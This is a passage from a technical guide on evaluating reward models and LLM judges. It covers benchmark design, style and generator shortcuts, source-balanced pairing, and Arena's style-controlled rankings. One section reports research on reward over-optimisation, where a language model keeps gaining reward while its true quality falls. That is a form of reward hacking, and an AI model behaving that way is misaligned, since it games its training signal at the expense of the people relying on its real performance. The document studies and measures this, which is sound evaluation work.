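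Fourteen reward models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.81 from one of 0.88, and many of the 14 are closely related. The top benchmarks also share material with the outcome tests. For example, PPE's correctness part and the best-of-N experiment both use the MATH and IFEval datasets. But RewardBench also shares material with the outcome tests, and it has the lowest correlation of the five benchmarks.

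### The best reward models for choosing were the worst for training

Malik and colleagues also used each of the 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models were built on Tülu models and trained on data that included the PPO prompts. These nine scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, so past a modest level, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference.

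Three other reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the three highest scores on RewardBench 2 and made the best picks in best-of-N sampling. In PPO, they produced averages of only 54.5 to 56.4, the lowest of the 14 working reward models. Two more, built on Tülu but trained on preference data with different prompts, reached 57.0 and 58.5. These five account for the negative correlations in the last column. Weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point didn't close the gap.

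The Tülu model wrote all the candidates in both experiments, so the difference can't come from mixing generators. But only PPO requires the reward model to stay reliable as the language model changes. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model used for training should share a lineage with the language model, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using it directly. They don't establish why a mismatch in lineage does so much harm.

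*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reached a compatible result, finding only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different language models. The paper recommends collecting more responses to each prompt rather than adding more prompts when the budget for building a benchmark is fixed.

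### Sixteen ways to build a mathematics test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) later varied the responses while keeping the task the same. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, they tested 16 evaluation designs with 14 reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They did this to find which design best predicts *reward over-optimisation*, in which a language model keeps gaining reward while its true performance lags behind or falls.

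To measure this, they had a language model write 1,024 solutions to each problem and let each reward model choose the best of N, for increasing N. A larger N puts more pressure on the reward model, because it gives more chances for a wrong solution that the reward model happens to like. One curve, $g$, tracks the reward model's own score for its choices. The other, $f$, tracks their true quality, such as the share that are correct. The degree of over-optimisation is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the true one:

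$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

$x$ measures how far selection has moved the output from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. $k$ is the end of the range tested. If the reward model's scores tracked true quality perfectly, $\gamma$ would be 0. Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 responses per reward model, so a smaller benchmark that predicts it would be useful.

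The next table shows how well eight of the designs predict $\gamma$, measured by $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the benchmark scores account for. Correctness is the measure of true quality. In the last three designs, the score is the average over all nine pairings of a right solution with a wrong one.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama 3 8B |
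|---|---|---|---|
| A person's | GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrite of the person's | GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
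| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | Three from random models | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics, and its scores give almost no information about over-optimisation. The human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that right and wrong responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness. The RewardMATH web page, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, gives the same advice and reports that RewardMATH scores are much more strongly linked to trained models' results than RewardBench scores are.

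They also advise drawing responses from many models. RM-Bench's design uses one right and one wrong GPT-4o solution, each in three styles. It does much worse than the last design in the table, which uses the same scoring but takes its solutions from random models.

This comparison varies more than the number of generators. Three versions of one wrong solution contain the same mistake, while three solutions from different models probably contain three different ones, so part of the improvement may come from having more mistakes to find. Using three independent GPT-4o solutions on each side would show how much. How closely the generators resemble the language model in use may also matter, since models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions for measuring $\gamma$, and their errors may be more like Qwen1.5 7B's than GPT-4o's.

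The design that pairs a GPT-4o rewrite with a random model's wrong solution complicates the argument against cross-generator pairs. The right solution always has GPT-4o's style, so a judge could score 100% by recognising that style. Yet the design accounts for 82% of the variation in $\gamma$ for one language model and 60% for the other. Evidently, a benchmark can still predict well when its data contains a shortcut, if the reward models mostly don't rely on it.

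The benchmark design that better predicts $\gamma$ doesn't always better predict the results of training. One design had an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another predicted $\gamma$ less well but exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore use over-optimisation as a check on a benchmark rather than as a target for its design.

They also tried their recipe outside mathematics, using three right and three wrong responses from various models. For code, nine reward models' scores on the resulting test predicted their best-of-16 results better than their RewardBench or RM-Bench scores did. For safety, the rank correlation was above 0.6, but $r^2$ was not statistically significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results. Those results relied on GPT-4o mini's judgments, which they consider unstable.

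The two recommendations seem to conflict, because different models write in different styles. Drawing both responses from the same pool of models helps, since each model can then supply right and wrong responses, but the stronger models will still supply more of the right ones. PPE's correctness part shows how to satisfy both recommendations, as each pair comes from one model and four models take turns supplying the pairs. Adding more models to such a set would increase the variety of mistakes without letting a judge pick the winner by recognising which model wrote it.

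## How can style be controlled when responses from different models must be compared?

Same-generator pairs are no use for ranking language models, because a ranking compares different models' responses. In July 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) launched a ranking that relies on reward models instead of fresh votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, those reward models draw on millions of earlier user votes. Anyone testing a judge for this job needs cross-generator pairs and has to limit how much style helps the judge, either when making the pairs or when analysing the results.

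### Making each generator win half the time

The earlier formula for a judge that looks only for formatting suggests one remedy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If generator A wins exactly half its pairs against generator B, then $q = 1/2$, the last bracket is zero, and the judge scores 50%, no matter how much the generators' formatting rates $a$ and $b$ differ.

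Yang and colleagues recommend this for future versions of EmoPrefer, under the name *source-balanced pairing*. The simplest method is to discard pairs. If A wins 80 of 100 pairs, the builder keeps B's 20 wins and 20 of A's, and discards the other 60. A builder with several checked responses from each model can avoid discarding pairs by deciding in advance which model will supply the right answer. The builder can also keep every pair, calculate the judge's accuracy separately on A's wins and B's wins, and average the two. B's 20 wins then determine half the score, so the margin of error stays large.

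Wins have to be balanced between every two generators, because a judge can score above chance by style alone even when overall win rates are equal. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, in equal numbers of response pairs. Each generator wins half its pairs overall, but a judge that ranks responses by style alone, with A's first and C's last, still gets two-thirds of the pairs right.

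Balancing also doesn't remove links between style and quality within one generator's responses. Suppose A formats 95% of its winning responses and 85% of its losing ones, while B formats 30% and 10%. If each wins half the comparisons, 62.5% of chosen responses and 47.5% of rejected ones have formatting, so the formatting judge scores 57.5%.

Noisy labels are a bigger problem in a balanced set. In the earlier example of noisy EmoPrefer labels, a perfect judge agreed with 75% of them. After balancing, it would agree with only about 65%, because many wins for the model that usually loses are labelling mistakes, and those wins now make up half the set.

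A balanced set can't show which generator is better, because its builder fixed how often each one wins. It can test a judge, which can then rank the generators on ordinary, unbalanced prompts.

### Matching lengths

Length matching keeps only the pairs whose two responses are about equally long. It leaves other cues in place, so generator identity still predicted the labels of EmoPrefer's length-matched pairs in the audit by Yang and colleagues. It can also discard nearly all the data. In EmoPrefer's first version, only one of the 574 pairs had descriptions within 15% of each other in length.

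The same team measured how much their probe relied on each cue by swapping that cue's values between the two descriptions. Swapping the generators' identities reversed 45% of the probe's decisions, and swapping the lengths reversed 32%. Matching lengths would therefore have dealt with only the weaker of the two cues.

Matching responses by length also selects unusual ones, such as a wordy model's shortest answers and a terse model's longest. Asking every model for about 200 words avoids this, though the benchmark then partly tests which models can keep to a word limit. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), which used LLM judges on AI companions' replies, adds that shorter responses don't by themselves show that length effects are gone.

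### Rewriting both responses in one style

A third model can rewrite both responses in the same plain format, which removes headings, lists and some of each generator's characteristic words. The rewrite may keep the order of points and the amount of detail, and Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the generator of most paraphrased responses.

Rewriting two responses doesn't necessarily make them more alike. When Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response in their benchmark, word overlap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suited their purpose, which was to break up phrasing that the two sides shared. A builder who wants a common style should specify it in detail, then train a classifier on the rewritten text to see whether it can still tell which model wrote each response.

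The greater risk is that a rewriter may change the content by correcting a mistake, adding one, or dropping the qualification that made a sentence true. Liu and colleagues used rewrites to develop BIASREDUCER, their method for editing reward models. They compared responses to see how a reward model's internal state changes when a response becomes longer or more confident, and they warn that rewriting can also introduce unrelated systematic changes. To separate out these changes, their method reserves one dimension for what all the rewrites have in common. For verbosity and emoji, it also subtracts the effect of a control rewrite.

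At a minimum, a benchmark builder should rewrite both responses in a pair and then check the label again. Checking is easy when a program can test the answer. It is harder when the label came from a vote, because the voter compared the original texts and may have chosen the one with headings, so the rewritten pair needs a new vote.

### Adding style to the ranking model

Statistical style control leaves the responses alone and corrects the ranking. Chatbot Arena's scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength $\beta$ and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site added differences in style to the prediction:

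$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, each $z_k$ measures how much more of feature $k$ A's response has, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together. The 2024 version used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For a feature $f$,

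$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. Before normalising, a 20-token gap gives a value of 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
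| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. The weights on Markdown shrink when the regression includes length, presumably because long responses tend to have more Markdown. This makes it hard to tell how much each feature matters on its own.

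The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Although length has by far the largest weight, correcting for length alone raised Opus only to 14th, and correcting for Markdown alone raised it to 8th. How far a model moves depends on the style of its responses as well as on the weights.

Arena still works this way. Its *FAQ* describes the ratings as Bradley–Terry with extra features for style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces an open-source package of the code. The features now cover more than style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, the response on the left had an advantage, and so did a model from the same organisation as the one that had written the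 earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each. Perhaps users like a reply that continues in a familiar style, but that can't be confirmed from the votes alone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists similar controls for a rival leaderboard, covering length, Markdown and loading time.

### Does style control remove real quality?

The regression can correct only for the features it includes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and a tone rating from Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Before that change, a model could have kept an advantage from its cheerful tone even in a ranking already corrected for other style features.

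A more serious objection is that style control may take away credit that a model deserves. The strengths $\beta$ already account for the average difference between two models, so the estimate of $\gamma$ comes mostly from variation between prompts. In effect, it measures whether a model wins more often when its response is longer than usual relative to its rival's. Voters might prefer those responses because they are long, or because they include useful content that takes up space. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

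Suppose A's responses are always one standard deviation longer than B's and A wins 60% of the votes. Subtracting the 0.249 for length from A's log-odds of winning leaves a predicted win rate of 54%. If voters like longer text for its own sake, 54% is the fairer figure. But if A's responses are longer because they show working that B's omit, the correction wrongly takes six percentage points off A's win rate.

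Tone raises the same difficulty. In Arena's votes, very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, a harsh reply was the right one for them, and a correction for tone would attribute part of its success to style.

LMSYS and Arena acknowledge that their analyses are observational. LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and Markdown, which would show how votes change when only the presentation does. Until such trials are run, it is safer to publish both rankings. The uncorrected ranking records what users chose, while the corrected one estimates what they would have chosen if the models had been alike on the measured features. That estimate depends on the assumption that those features do not themselves make a response better.

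A builder can use the same regression to audit a judge by fitting it once to people's choices and once to the judge's choices on the same pairs. A judge that is more consistent than individual voters will have larger style weights and a wider spread of model strengths, so the builder divides each style weight by the spread of the strengths from the same fit before comparing the two. If the judge's weight on length is still far above the voters', length affects its choices more than theirs.

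### Pairs in which style and label conflict

A benchmark builder can leave style cues in and report accuracy separately on pairs where the cues favor the wrong response. The misleading cue is generator identity in counter-stereotypical pairs and elaborate presentation in RM-Bench's Hard pairs, which mostly use one generator.

In the BIASREDUCER paper (September 2026), Liu and colleagues controlled for style using real votes between different models. Their test set, Arena-StyleConflict, comes from a public release of about 140,000 Arena comparisons. They kept single-turn English conversations that didn't involve code and in which the user had picked a winner. From these they selected pairs in which the user preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs, all with their original text.

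The table shows five reward models' accuracy on the set before and after the team edited the models' last layers to reduce several biases at once.

| Reward model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.30 | 56.05 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.90 | 39.65 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.10 | 45.15 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.20 | 43.55 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.70 | 69.55 |
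| Average | 32.84 | 50.79 |

The user chose the shorter response in every pair, so a rule that always picks the shorter response would score 100% and the opposite rule would score 0%. As with RM-Bench's Hard accuracy, a gain after editing could therefore come from a new preference for short responses. A mirror set, in which users preferred the longer response, would help to check for this, because accuracy on it would fall if the edit had only shifted the reward model towards short responses.

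A good judge wouldn't score 100% either, because each label is one person's vote. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons between a long and a short response, most readers would prefer the long one in 600 and the short one in 400, and a single voter agrees with the majority three times out of four. The short response then gets 450 votes, 300 in pairs where the majority prefers it and 150 in pairs where the majority prefers the long one. A judge that always matched the majority would score 67% on those 450 pairs.

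The real proportions are unknown, but scores of 20% to 36% are low enough to suggest that four of the five reward models put too much weight on length or on something correlated with it. The set can't be used to tell which, because different models wrote the two responses, and the wordier model may also have a tone or vocabulary that the reward model scores higher.

### Checking an imaginary benchmark

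Suppose a builder has 1,000 pairs with responses from three generators and wants to know how much style could affect benchmark scores. The first step is to count how often each generator's response is preferred over each of the others'.

| Generators | Pairs | Usual winner | Usual winner's wins | Other generator's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 400 | A | 280 | 120 |
| A and C | 300 | A | 240 | 60 |
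| B and C | 300 | B | 180 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 700 | 300 |

The generator prior, which always picks the response from the model that usually wins, scores 70%. Strictly, the builder should calculate win rates on some of the pairs and test the rule on the rest, but with margins this wide the result would hardly change. The 300 pairs the rule gets wrong are the counter-stereotypical ones.

Next the builder scores a rule that always picks the longer response and runs two judges, X and Y. For simplicity, we assume each judge's accuracy in the two middle columns is the same for every pair of generators, so the last column is also the judge's score on a source-balanced benchmark.

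| Predictor | All pairs | 700 pairs the usual winner won | 300 counter-stereotypical pairs | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator prior | 70.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Longer response | 62.0 | 72.9 | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| Judge X | 74.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| Judge Y | 70.8 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |

On the full set, X leads Y by about three points, and Y barely beats a prior that always picks the generator that usually wins, without reading the responses. Y looks better on the counter-stereotypical pairs, where the usual winner lost. X still picks the usual winner in 68% of those pairs, while Y is about equally accurate whichever generator wins. However, X does more than follow the prior. It is right on 96 pairs that the prior gets wrong and wrong on 56 that the prior gets right, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

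Before concluding that X is biased, the builder should have new annotators relabel the 300 pairs, mixed with 300 of the others so that the annotators can't guess the purpose. If they reverse many of the original labels on the first 300, X may have been right to score the usual winner higher. The builder can test X for length bias in a similar way, using the 380 pairs in which the shorter response won.

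Finally, the builder removes the difference between generators by making 500 new pairs in which model A wrote both responses. Scores depend on which model wrote the pairs, so the builder then makes another 500 in which model C wrote both.

| Pairs | Longer response | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrote both responses | 53 | 61 | 69 |
| C wrote both responses | 51 | 67 | 74 |

Both judges score higher on C's pairs than on A's, so neither column measures a judge's general accuracy. But Y leads X by 8 points on one set and 7 on the other, and length is of little help in picking the better response in either set, which supports choosing Y. If X had led on A's pairs and Y on C's, the builder would need pairs from more generators before choosing a judge.
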